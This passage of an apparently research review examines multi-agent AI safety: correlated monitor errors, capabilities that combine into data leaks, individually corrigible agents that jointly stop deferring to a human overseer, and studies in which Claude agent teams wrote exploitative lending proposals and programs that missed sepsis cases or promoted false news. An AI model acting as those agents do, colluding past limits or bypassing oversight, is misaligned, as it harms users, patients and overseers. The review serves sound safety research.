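The pipeline's figure barely changes unless errors overlap heavily, and its lower limit of 80% holds whether or not the errors are independent. Overlap affects the panel's figure far more. Suppose every reviewer misses the same 5% of mistakes, and each independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 10% overall, but the panel now misses 5%, fifty times the rate for independent reviewers, and adding more reviewers would hardly reduce it.

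Language models are likely to share errors, because copies of one model have the same parameters and different models may have learned from similar text and comparisons. If the comparisons favoured agreement with a false belief, a whole panel of models might endorse it. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that when one copy of a model misbehaves in some context, other copies are likely to follow, and recommends choosing monitors from a different model family. This should help, but it may not make errors independent, since different models gave such similar answers in Jiang and colleagues' experiment.

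The arithmetic for pipelines also applies to a single agent that takes twenty steps, so it does not show that dividing the work is dangerous. It also leaves out repair. If a check catches 90% of failed steps and the system then redoes them correctly, the failure rate per step falls to 0.1% and the pipeline succeeds 98% of the time. Many failed steps only waste time, so accumulated error is mainly a reliability problem. It becomes a safety problem when a failed step does harm before anyone can correct it.

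### Abilities that are harmless apart

Agents can cause harm together even if none of them makes an error. Suppose one agent can read a company's confidential files but cannot send messages outside the company, while another can send such messages but cannot read the files. Neither can leak a file alone, but they can leak one together if they can communicate with each other.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two safe sets of capabilities can combine into an unsafe one. The formal model consists of a set of capabilities and a list of rules, each specifying that certain capabilities together enable another. The closure of a set is everything an agent can reach from it by applying the rules repeatedly. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing on a list of forbidden outcomes.

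The proof needs three capabilities and one rule. In the example, the rule is that file access and outside messaging together enable a leak. The closure of file access alone contains only file access, and likewise for messaging, so each is safe on its own. The closure of the two together contains the leak. This can happen only if at least one rule has two or more preconditions. If every rule had only one, anything two agents could reach together would already be reachable by one of them alone.

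This small counterexample refutes the claim that safe parts always make a safe whole, but it does not show how often safe parts make an unsafe one. Spera also examined 900 records of agents using several tools and found that 42.6% contained a step that needed two or more capabilities at once. Such joint requirements are therefore common in ordinary work, although the figure does not measure how often they lead to a forbidden outcome. Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon is old. Security researchers, for example, have long studied how attackers combine separate permissions to gain a higher level of access.

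Checks on individual agents can guarantee a safe system if they enforce a common limit, so Spera goes too far in concluding that checking components individually can never do so, however carefully developers design the components. In this model, every subset of a safe set of capabilities is also safe. If a developer chooses one safe set and gives each agent only capabilities from it, every combination of the agents will be safe. The company in the example could deny outside messaging to all its agents. Such a limit makes the agents somewhat less useful.

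A developer who knows all the rules can also test any combination by computing its closure, which takes time roughly proportional to the size of the rule list. Listing every minimal dangerous combination in advance is much harder. More fundamentally, nobody has a complete list of what language models can do with one another's output.

Another of Spera's theorems, on diminishing returns, is false. It states that a new capability enlarges the closure less when an agent already has more capabilities. In the three-capability example, adding messaging to an empty set enlarges the closure by one item, but adding it to file access enlarges it by two. The central theorem is unaffected because its proof does not use this claim, but a proposed method for choosing capabilities relies on it and loses its guarantee.

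The theorem concerns what agents can do, whereas RLHF mostly changes what a model tends to do. A general-purpose model may already have most of the relevant skills, so the theorem fits best when developers deliberately divide permissions, tools or information between agents. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) studies a realistic case in which agents exchange facts that each is allowed to share but that together support a prohibited action. The researchers look for the messages that made the violation possible and test their explanation by intervening on those messages. People can also produce the effect on purpose. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that combining models made harmful results much easier to obtain than using any one of them.

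### Agents that serve different people

A population of agents can do harm without a forbidden outcome or a mistake, because the interests of their users conflict. Suppose two people each ask an agent to obtain a permit from the same city office. Each agent can send one request or resend it constantly. In this table, the first number in each cell is the benefit to the first user and the second number is the benefit to the second user:

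| | Second agent sends one request | Second agent resends constantly |
|---|---|---|
| First agent sends one request | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First agent resends constantly | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Resending is better for the first user whatever the second agent does. It gives the first user 4 instead of 3 if the second agent does not resend, and 1 instead of 0 if it does. The same is true for the second user, so both agents resend, the office slows down, and each user gets 1 when both could have had 3, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

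Ordinary preference tuning would not solve the problem and could make it worse. If labelers judge each response by how well it serves the user, and the other agent's behaviour stays fixed, they will prefer resending in every comparison. Optimising more strongly for these preferences then makes resending more likely.

The result assumes that agents care only about their own users, meet once and cannot make binding agreements. Agents may hold back if they have learned from demonstrations or written principles not to flood a public service, or if the office charges for each request. Repeated meetings can also help. Suppose that after each meeting the agents meet again with probability $\delta$, and that each sends one request until the other resends, then resends at every later meeting. Continued restraint is worth $3/(1-\delta)$ in total, while resending now is worth $4 + \delta/(1-\delta)$,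 so restraint is at least as good if $\delta$ is at least one third. But cooperation between agents can harm outsiders, as when sellers' agents keep prices high together.

The two users would face the same dilemma if they wrote to the office themselves, so the agents did not create the conflict. But the agents may worsen it by making repeated requests almost effortless.

### Learning joint behaviour from preferences

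Developers could instead train the agents together, using people's preferences between joint outcomes. A common aim is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that comparisons involving only the equilibrium are not enough to find it.

The proof uses two games. In each, two players choose between options A and B. The first player wants the reward to be high, and the second wants it to be low.

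| First player | Second player | Reward in game 1 | Reward in game 2 | In the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| A | B | 1 | 0 | No |
| B | A | 0 | 1 | No |
| B | B | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

In game 1, the equilibrium is for both players to choose A, and in game 2, it is for both to choose B. The data include both equilibria, but the two have equal rewards, so comparisons between them split 50–50 in either game. No amount of such data reveals which game the players are in. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and whatever policies an algorithm chooses, the players' possible gains from switching add up to at least 0.5 in at least one of the two games.

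For a single agent, a suitably cautious algorithm needs only data that cover the agent's best policy. With several agents, it also needs data on what would happen if one of them acted differently. Zhang and colleagues prove that data are sufficient if they cover the equilibrium and every change that one player could make to it. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) describes this requirement as a cross in the table of a two-player game, made up of the row and column that pass through the equilibrium. If each player has ten options, the cross contains 19 of the 100 combinations. With five players, the corresponding set contains 46 of 100,000. The same paper shows that covering a narrower set of changes can sometimes suffice. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) notes that data covering every combination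 are rarely available in practice.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the theory on small game-playing agents, using simulated preferences. In Overcooked, a game in which two agents share a kitchen, agents trained only on data from pairs of experts scored 3 on average. Replacing a quarter of the data with random play raised the score to 35. When another quarter came from experts paired with weaker partners, it rose to 222. In a simpler game, in which agents spread out to cover landmarks, the choice of data made almost no difference.

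The usual comparisons between two chatbot responses involve no other agent, so they contain no information about other agents' alternatives. Better data would still not guarantee a good result. In the permit example, both agents resend at equilibrium, and both users lose.

### Correctable agents that form an uncorrectable group

Safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) asks whether a group of corrigible agents is also corrigible. It extends an earlier model in which one agent can take an action, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide. The agent does not know how much the action would benefit the person. Waiting is useful because the person does know, but sometimes the person chooses badly.

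Suppose the agent's belief about the benefit follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, and let $\tau$ measure how error-prone the person is. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent waits exactly when

$$|\mu| \le \frac{v}{2\tau}$$

When $v$ and $\tau$ both equal 1, the agent waits if $\mu$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Outside that range, it is so confident that it expects more harm from the person's mistakes than benefit from the person's knowledge.

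In their main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager can stop both. Each agent expects a benefit of 0.48 from its own campaign alone and −0.48 from the other's. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the result is 40% of the first campaign's benefit plus 60% of the second's. Each cell shows what the first agent expects, followed by what the second expects:

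| | Second launches | Second waits | Second switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| First waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| First switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the second agent is off, the first prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48), so it is corrigible by itself, as is the second agent. But if the second agent is on and waits, the first expects 0.41 from launching and 0.39 from waiting. If the first launches, the second also does better by launching. The only equilibrium in which neither agent chooses at random is for both to launch, although both expect a better result if both wait. Waiting is unattractive because the manager might then run only the other campaign, which each agent expects to lose money.

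The bad equilibrium exists over a fair part of the range in which each agent alone would wait, although the example's margins are small and its value of 0.48 is close to the limit of 0.5. Applying the same condition to each agent's contribution to the joint result shows that launching is the best reply to launching for both agents whenever their optimism about their own campaign, and their matching pessimism about the other, exceeds 0.3. For values above 0.3 but closer to it, both waiting can be an equilibrium too.

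Corrigibility does carry over, for any number of agents, if the benefit of their combined actions is the sum of the separate benefits. The other agents' contribution is then the same whether a given agent acts or waits, so it cancels out of the comparison. A small departure from the sum can break this result. If acting together adds a bonus of 0.15, an agent with $\mu = 0.4$ behaves as if $\mu$ were 0.55 and stops waiting. Corrigibility would also carry over if the manager always chose the best available option, because neither agent could then do better than to wait.

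The advertising agents answer to the same manager, so they fail because their beliefs differ, not because their users compete. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give an example with separate overseers, in which two nations' systems detect a cyber threat. Each nation gets a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for approval and 3 if both act without it. If only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each system expects the other to do.

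In these models the agents choose simultaneously, cannot communicate and calculate expected benefits exactly. Nobody has shown that language models decide in this way whether to defer to people. The result shows that a test of an agent's willingness to wait may not predict its behaviour when another agent is present, but it is not an estimate of how often deployed agents would stop waiting.

### When safety does compose

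Software engineers regularly prove that a large program is safe by proving properties of its parts. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each part has a contract that states what it requires of its inputs and what it guarantees about its output when those requirements are met. If the first part's guarantee satisfies the second part's requirement, the two contracts combine into one for the whole.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation*, apply this to a program that stores data in numbered buckets. One function divides a key by the number of buckets and returns the remainder. It requires a nonzero number of buckets, since division by zero would crash the program, and guarantees a result smaller than that number. Another function requires such a result, because otherwise it would read memory outside the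 list of buckets. The caller always passes 10 as the number of buckets, so both requirements hold. They verified parts written in two programming languages separately, combined the results into a proof for the whole program, and checked the proof by computer. The method works even though the two parts call each other.

Applying this to language models would require at least three things:

- A precise description of the acceptable inputs. This is easy for a number that must not be zero, and hard for a paragraph of text.
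- A promise that holds for every acceptable input, which RLHF does not supply.
- Evidence that each model's output meets the next model's requirements, including when the first model makes a mistake.

A weaker form of contract holds with a stated probability instead of with certainty. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three successive checks for a single agent, such as a robot in a care home. The first compares the robot's plan with its instructions and rules, the second decides whether current conditions permit the plan, and the third controls the robot's movements. If each check achieves its guarantee with probability 99%, all three do so at least 97% of the time, even if their failures are related. But developers must still measure those probabilities under realistic conditions and notice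 when conditions change, so the problem of changed inputs remains. The paper leaves systems of several agents as an open problem.

Exact contracts are easier to write for an agent's actions than for its words. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) presents ContrAgent, which converts rules about an agent's use of tools, such as requiring approval before any payment, into small programs that check each call. The verdict does not depend on how persuasive a message was or who wrote it. The paper covers single agents and leaves contracts between agents to future work.

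Contracts enforced by ordinary programs could prevent several of the failures above. A rule against outside messaging would stop the leak, and a limit of one request per person would remove the permit dilemma. But someone must first identify the danger and write the rule. In the original permit example, both agents could satisfy a contract to serve their users and still produce the bad outcome.

### Does alignment ever compose?

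*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes a broader claim: "Alignment does not compose." Großmann argues that if aligning individual models is supposed to justify deploying them, they must stay aligned when they interact with other aligned models. Needing a separate standard for groups would show that they do not. The same problem would recur when groups interact with institutions and the public, so developers would have to establish alignment again at every level.

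Elsewhere in the paper, Großmann makes the weaker claim that alignment "does not generally compose". This is easier to defend, because one counterexample is enough to show that a property does not always carry over. Showing that it never does would require ruling out cases such as corrigible agents whose benefits add up, or agents that all work within one safe set of permissions. The weaker claim still implies that good test results for a model do not settle whether a system built from it is safe.

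The experimental support is less direct than the formal arguments. Großmann cites several studies in which groups behaved worse than their members or departed from their members' defaults, but acknowledges that none established that the members were perfectly aligned to begin with, so the groups may have exposed faults the models already had. In simulations with 50 agents, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that interaction could move a group away from the opinion it would naturally settle on, but only for some combinations of model and question.

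Having to recheck safety at each level is also a smaller problem than Großmann suggests. Engineers have to check the connections between software modules as well as the modules, and they can still build reliable software. The stronger part of the objection is that societies have no fixed list of connections to check, and that people and institutions change their behaviour in response to AI.

Whether good behaviour lasts in a population may also depend on its members' principles. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) studies an imaginary economy in which AI farmers grow barley or hops and must trade to brew beer. Each farmer gives some of the beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. A farmer that gives away half has half as much to invest as one that keeps everything, so generous farmers gradually make up a shrinking share of the economy.

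Refusing to trade with selfish farmers can reverse this. Suppose a share $x$ of farmers give away half their beer and trade only with one another, while the rest keep everything. A generous farmer finds a willing partner with probability $x$ and then invests half its beer, for an average of $x/2$. A selfish farmer can trade only with other selfish farmers, so it invests $1-x$ on average. The generous farmers expand faster when $x/2 > 1-x$, that is, when they make up more than two thirds of the population. Below that level, refusing to trade speeds up their decline.

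Chassang therefore proposes "pragmatic" enforcers, which share their beer and exclude others only while they form a large enough majority. In simulations with language models that could revise their own written principles, simple altruism disappeared quickly. Strict enforcement lasted longer but then collapsed, and pragmatic enforcement kept sharing higher for longer than any alternative tested. This is some evidence that developers can choose principles that survive competition better. But every farmer in the simulation could read its trading partner's principles before deciding whether to trade, and agents from different companies may have no reliable way to do that.

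## Experiments comparing one agent with a team of the same model

Formal arguments show that good behaviour need not carry over from one agent to a team, but they don't show how often it fails to with real models. The most direct test is to give the same task to a single agent and to a team built from the same model, as two linked studies did. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that teams served a client's business goals better than single agents did, but behaved less ethically. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause and tested remedies. All four researchers on the later study had worked on the earlier one, and Anthropic staff took part in both, so the later study is not an independent replication.

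### Twelve tasks that set business against ethics

Shen and colleagues set up an imaginary consultancy and an imaginary software company. The consultancy received ten requests from clients, each inspired by the enforcement actions of a different US federal agency. One came from a bank whose most profitable borrowers were often low-income households and members of minority groups, because they extended their loans and paid late fees. The bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25% within 18 months. Countrywide Financial, a real lender, paid $335 million to settle claims that it charged minority borrowers more.

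The agents in the consultancy had roles such as research director, cost analyst or web-search intern, and they emailed one another. A communications director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received the whole request and a list of the same roles, and was told to simulate a discussion among them before writing. This made the comparison fairer, because playing a consultant might itself change how a model behaves.

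Seven language models from several developers graded the proposals from 1 to 7 on two rubrics. The business rubric came from consulting competitions. The ethics rubric came from the constitution Anthropic publishes to specify how its Claude models should behave, and it covered topics such as discrimination, privacy and cruelty. A low ethics score therefore means that a proposal departed from Anthropic's standard for the model. Shen and colleagues do not claim to measure ethics more broadly.

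With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams across the ten requests. On the bank's request, a single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested financial education and clearer fees instead. A team proposed finding customers in zip codes where household incomes were below $45,000, sending them automatic refinancing offers, and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators. In a blog post about the study, Shen and colleagues report that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on this request, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

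Refusals account for about 22% of the gap. Single agents refused more often, and the graders gave refusals almost full marks for ethics. When Shen and colleagues removed every refusal, the gap fell to 2.27 points. On a request to increase sales of a painkiller, for example, single agents that wrote a proposal still averaged 5.16, compared with 3.42 for teams.

The language models that served as graders might also have rewarded cautious wording. To check, the researchers paid crowdworkers to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which came from teams. The crowdworkers were told to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, so caveats earned no credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 and the teams' proposals 0.38. The language models gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42, so the gap was in the same direction but somewhat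 smaller for people. People's ratings of individual proposals agreed only moderately with the models' scores (a correlation of 0.57). Only one person rated each proposal, so the study could not measure how much people agreed with one another.

The software company had to build two programs. One recommended 50 news articles, using data in which false articles tended to attract more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers didn't need graders for these tasks because they could run the finished programs and count the false articles and missed cases. Teams again did better on the business goal and worse on ethics, though by smaller margins than in the consultancy.

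### What happened with other models

Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had evaluated specifically for safety as an agent. They wanted to separate two kinds of improvement. The newer model might be more cautious everywhere, which would leave the gap between one agent and a team as it was, or it might behave better in teams in particular. They fitted this regression:

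$$\text{score} = b_0 + b_1\,\text{team} + b_2\,\text{new} + b_3\,(\text{team}\times\text{new})$$

Here *team* is 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, and *new* is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. The coefficient $b_1$ is the team's score minus the single agent's with the old model, $b_2$ is how much the single agent improved with the new one, and $b_3$ is how much more the team improved than the single agent. The gap with Opus 4.5 is therefore $b_1 + b_3$. These are the results for ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1:

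| Setting | Gap with Opus 4.1 ($b_1$) | Single agent's improvement ($b_2$) | Team's extra improvement ($b_3$) | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | 0.066 | 0.438 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | 0.024 | 0.147 | −0.007 |
| News | −0.142 | 0.213 | 0.000 | −0.142 |

In the consultancy and sepsis settings, the gap almost disappeared. On the news task, the single agent and the team improved equally, so the gap stayed the same. Despite this gap, the Opus 4.5 team recommended fewer false articles than a single Opus 4.1 agent had, and its ethics score was 0.071 higher.

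The improvement in the consultancy came with a drop in the teams' lead on business goals, from 0.550 to 0.062, so the new model's teams behaved more like single agents in both respects. Despite the better average, some Opus 4.5 teams still wrote proposals with very low ethics scores on two of the ten requests, one about a car plant and the other about an election campaign.

Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap between single agents and teams with OpenAI's models. Single agents using GPT-4.1 scored about as badly on ethics as teams did, so the teams had little room to score lower. With GPT-5-mini, the teams often failed at the work because agents did not send emails or formatted them wrongly. A rubric based on Claude's constitution may also be the wrong standard for these models, so the researchers wrote another from OpenAI's own behaviour specification. Under that rubric, single agents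 and teams differed on only some requests, such as the bank's, where the gap was 1.4 points. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how closely the company trained these models on that specification.

The team's structure affected ethics much less than the model did. The researchers generated 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents and varied who reported to whom and who could email whom, but these choices had little effect. They also varied the share of agents instructed to ignore ethics, which did matter.

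### One manager and eight coders

Srinivasan and colleagues went back to the sepsis and news tasks with five Claude models. Their basic team had a project manager and eight coders. The manager read the task, divided it into eight parts and gave one to each coder. The coders could read and edit files in a shared folder but could not message one another. The single agent did the whole task. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times.

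For the sepsis task, the agents had 400 patient records to work with, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. The instructions set two targets: catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. To catch 95% of 28 cases, a program must find 27 of them. Even a perfect program that treated those 27 patients and nobody else would spend

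$$\frac{27 \times \$4{,}000 + 73 \times \$500}{100} = \$1{,}445$$

per patient, which is well over the limit. A program that kept to $1,000 could treat at most 14 of the 100 patients, so it would miss at least half of the sepsis cases. The agents had to give up at least one of the targets, and the description of the task told them that a missed case was fatal.

The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught. On the news task, it was the share of recommended articles that were genuine. The table shows how many percentage points higher single agents scored than teams:

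| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

These results give no reason to expect more capable models to close or widen the gap between a single agent and a team. The three most capable models have the largest gaps on the sepsis task, but Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, has the smallest gap on the news task. A small gap on one task also did not predict a small gap on the other. The results cover only two tasks and five models from one developer, so a trend could still exist across a wider range of work.

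A team can perform nearly as well as a single agent and still be unsafe. Sonnet 4.6 teams caught almost as many sepsis cases as single agents, but their score rose by 19 points when the researchers changed the teams' instructions and roles. Both the original teams and the single agents had been missing cases that the model could catch.

The details of the set-up also matter. The sepsis gap for Opus 4.1 was about 15 points in the earlier study and 5 in this one. Shen and colleagues found almost no sepsis gap with Opus 4.5, but Srinivasan and colleagues found a 35-point gap with its successor, Opus 4.6. They did not test Opus 4.5, so we cannot tell how much of that difference comes from the model and how much from the design of the team.

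### Diffusion of responsibility

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group fail to do what each would have done alone. The idea comes from research on why people in a crowd often fail to help in an emergency, where each person may feel less responsible because others are there. Diffusion of responsibility does not fully explain even human behavior. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) points out that some bystanders later say they had not expected anyone else to step in.

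Srinivasan and colleagues apply the term to AI agents only to describe observable behaviour, so it does not require a model to feel anything. The transcripts from the two studies contain several forms of this behaviour.

Agents overlooked constraints when a manager divided the work. In the consultancy, agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, but agents with a narrow one, such as financial projections, did their part without considering them. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote documentation that described the team's goal as minimising misinformation, while another agent wrote code that ranked articles higher if they seemed more likely to be false. Of the 50 articles the program recommended, 88% were false. In the matching run, a single agent wrote a program that penalised suspect articles, and 20% of its recommendations were false.

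Objections often had no effect. Some consultancy agents emailed colleagues about ethical problems, but the colleagues were busy with their own parts of the work, ignored the emails, and then stopped writing to the agents who had objected. Other agents responded to an unethical suggestion by adding caveats to it. Shen and colleagues think that training to be helpful contributes to this, because agents tend to accommodate a colleague's request when they might have refused the same request from a user. If so, preference tuning is partly responsible for the failure, but neither study compared a model before and after that tuning.

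Finally, teams often failed to test the whole system. A coder could finish and check one part without running the complete program on patient records. Sometimes an agent saw that the program was missing patients but didn't fix the problem because it was outside its assigned part. Srinivasan and colleagues note that this can be sensible, since an agent that rewrites others' work without permission can also do damage. But if every coder stays within its part and the manager doesn't check the result, nobody fixes errors that could harm patients.

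### How much the missing checks explain

To measure the importance of these behaviours, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts of each sepsis run and answer three questions. Did any agent test the complete program on real data? Did any agent see that the program was failing patients? If so, did any agent try to fix it? The model had to support every "yes" with a quotation. When the agents were Mythos Preview, teams did worse than single agents on all three questions, although any of a team's nine agents could have taken each step.

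The researchers then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through others. It covered 1,054 runs and began by comparing single agents with teams of the same model. Single agents scored 0.241 higher, meaning that their programs caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases. The analysis then added the answers to the three questions one at a time:

| What the comparison holds equal | Single agents' advantage |
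|---|---|
| Model only | 0.241 |
| Model and testing | 0.184 |
| Model, testing and discovery of harm | 0.168 |
| Model, testing, discovery and attempted fixes | 0.039 |

Among runs that were alike in all three behaviours, single agents had only a small advantage, which was not statistically significant. The three behaviours account for $(0.241 - 0.039)/0.241$, or 84%, of the gap. Most of the reduction comes at the last step, when attempts to fix the problem are taken into account.

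These results don't prove that the missing checks caused the gap. The researchers randomly assigned each run to a single agent or a team, so the difference in safety is an effect of that arrangement. But they did not assign the testing and fixing. Something else, such as a more careful plan at the start, could have led some runs both to test the program and to treat more patients. One coefficient shows that, with testing and fixing held equal, runs in which an agent discovered harm scored about 18 points lower. This is probably because bad programs gave agents more harm to discover, since discovering missed cases would hardly cause a program to miss them.

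The labels are another weakness. The researchers gave the labelling model each run's outcome so that it could recognise harm. They instructed it not to reason backwards from the outcome, but it may still have searched more thoroughly for attempted fixes in runs that ended well.

The explanation also fits the news task much less well. The three behaviours reduced the single agents' advantage only from 0.124 to 0.104, which was not statistically significant, so most of the gap remains unexplained. Agents in the basic teams noticed the misinformation in about 7% of runs, compared with 27% for harm on the sepsis task.

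### Which remedies worked

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several changes to the basic team:

- A group chat let all nine agents raise problems and settle questions about how their parts fitted together.
- Peer review required a reviewer to approve each part. The reviewers were either extra agents, the other coders or the manager. In some versions, they also had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.
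- Shared responsibility meant telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety and should fix any problem, whoever's part it was in.
- Central responsibility meant that coders had to report safety concerns to the manager, who would decide what to do.
- A safety lead was one coder whom the manager put in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file.
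- A safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, set out the safety requirements for the whole system.

Neither peer review nor the group chat reliably brought teams up to the level of a single agent. Even reviewers told to test the effect on the whole system did not close the gap. A transcript from the earlier study suggests one reason. One agent asked another to approve a strategy that would maximise misinformation, and the second agent agreed, although its own method was more balanced.

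A safety lead and a safety document worked best together. The table shows the average improvement over the basic team across the five models, in percentage points, with the single agent for comparison. The middle column shows how much of the sepsis improvement remained after accounting for testing, discovery and attempted fixes.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | Sepsis, remaining | News |
|---|---|---|---|
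| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 8.5 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 12.4 |

The lead and the document seem to work in different ways. Almost all of the document's benefit remained after accounting for the three behaviours, so the document probably did not make agents test or repair more. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder more cautious when writing their own part. The lead's benefit mostly disappeared after the same adjustment, which is consistent with the lead testing the program and fixing what was wrong.

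The comparison between a safety lead and shared responsibility is, in some ways, better evidence for diffusion of responsibility than the mediation analysis, because the researchers chose which teams got which instructions. Every coder with shared responsibility had permission to fix any part of the system, just as the lead did, but only naming one agent worked fairly reliably. However, safety was explicitly the lead's job, while the other coders had to fit it around their own parts, so the benefit may have come partly from dedicating one agent's effort to safety.

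Giving sepsis teams both a lead and a document raised their scores above those of the average single agent, and also helped in the worst tenth of runs. To check whether the gain came only from mentioning safety, the researchers gave some single agents a similar reminder. The improved teams scored within the range covered by single agents with and without the reminder. The lead and document helped less on the news task, where Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind the single agent.

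The approach also worked in the consultancy. Srinivasan and colleagues added an independent ethics lead with authority over the team, and with Opus 4.1 this alone raised ethics scores above those of a single agent. Adding a safety document raised them further. Opus 4.7 also had some gap between single agents and teams in this setting, while the other models had smaller ones. But these comparisons exclude runs that produced no proposal. In one set of single-agent runs, where Sonnet 4.6 was instructed to put business first, this removed up to 124 of 150 runs. If many of those were refusals, the remaining proposals make the single agent look less ethical than it was.

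### What the design can and cannot show

The impossible targets are useful for measurement, because a careful team and a reckless one might get the same score if a program could meet both targets. But they leave no correct answer. An engineer could ask the client which target mattered more, while these agents had to choose. In the later study's news task, neither target could be met. The test set had only 45 genuine articles, so at least 10% of any full list of 50 had to be false, and the target was 5%. The 50 most popular articles had about 4.3 million views in total, and the target was 5 million. The gap therefore shows how teams behave when they can't meet every target, and it may be smaller or absent in ordinary work.

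A single agent is a suitable standard for testing whether good behaviour carries over to a team, but its choice is not always the best one. The sepsis score counts only missed cases, so a program that treats every patient gets a perfect safety score, however much unnecessary treatment it causes. In the earlier study, single agents using Opus 4.5 mostly wrote programs that treated everyone by default, while teams tried to identify the patients at risk. Some of the teams' scores were therefore lower because they attempted something a hospital would want. Still, when a disease can be fatal and a program misses many cases, it is reasonable to call that program less safe.

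The business rubric in the consultancy has a similar bias. It scored proposals on whether they addressed the client's problem instead of switching to an easier or more ethical one, so a single agent that offered the bank an honest alternative was bound to lose points. This exaggerates the teams' lead on business goals but does not affect the ethics gap.

Reliance on language models for grading is less of a concern because the software tasks were scored without them, and human raters confirmed the direction of the gap in the consultancy. Srinivasan and colleagues used two graders that agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.95 on ethics, but both were Claude models and could share the same biases.

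The biggest limit is the choice of models. The clear gaps between one agent and a team all involve Claude models, whose training combines several methods, so neither study shows what RLHF alone contributes. It is also unclear whether the gaps depend on having a team. A useful control would be one agent that works through the manager's eight parts in separate sessions, without seeing the whole task. If that agent did as badly as the team, the cause would be the division of work rather than the presence of other agents.

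### Evidence from other research groups

The closest thing to an independent replication uses GPT-4o. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, built simulated workplaces in which agents had to follow rules from privacy laws and security standards while urgent messages from apparent superiors pressed them to take shortcuts. They ran the same model as a single agent and in three existing team frameworks, with the same statement of the rules in every agent's instructions:

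| Arrangement | Compliance with the rules | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 88.5% |
| Team that debates decisions | 70.3% | 89.1% |
| Team with fixed roles and procedures | 65.7% | 91.8% |
| Team with a hierarchy | 38.5% | 96.8% |

The arrangements that completed more tasks also broke more rules, a trade-off that Shen and colleagues also found with Claude. But the size of the gap depended heavily on the framework, and the debating team was almost as compliant as the single agent. The frameworks differ in their instructions and working methods, not only in the number of agents. For example, the single agent had to write out its reasoning before each action, which may have helped it notice the rules. Zhao and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's poor result to diffusion of responsibility, but they did not test that explanation.

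In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked six models, none of them Claude, to rate how acceptable it would be to harm one person for the benefit of several. Each model answered alone and then in a discussion with one or two copies of itself. Groups accepted harm more than single models did when the harm was direct, such as pushing someone, but ratings did not change significantly when it was indirect, such as flipping a switch. With GPT-4.1, the shift appeared only in groups of three. The models did not divide up the work, so narrow tasks cannot explain the result. It is debatable whether the groups judged worse, since many moral philosophers would accept harming one person to save more.

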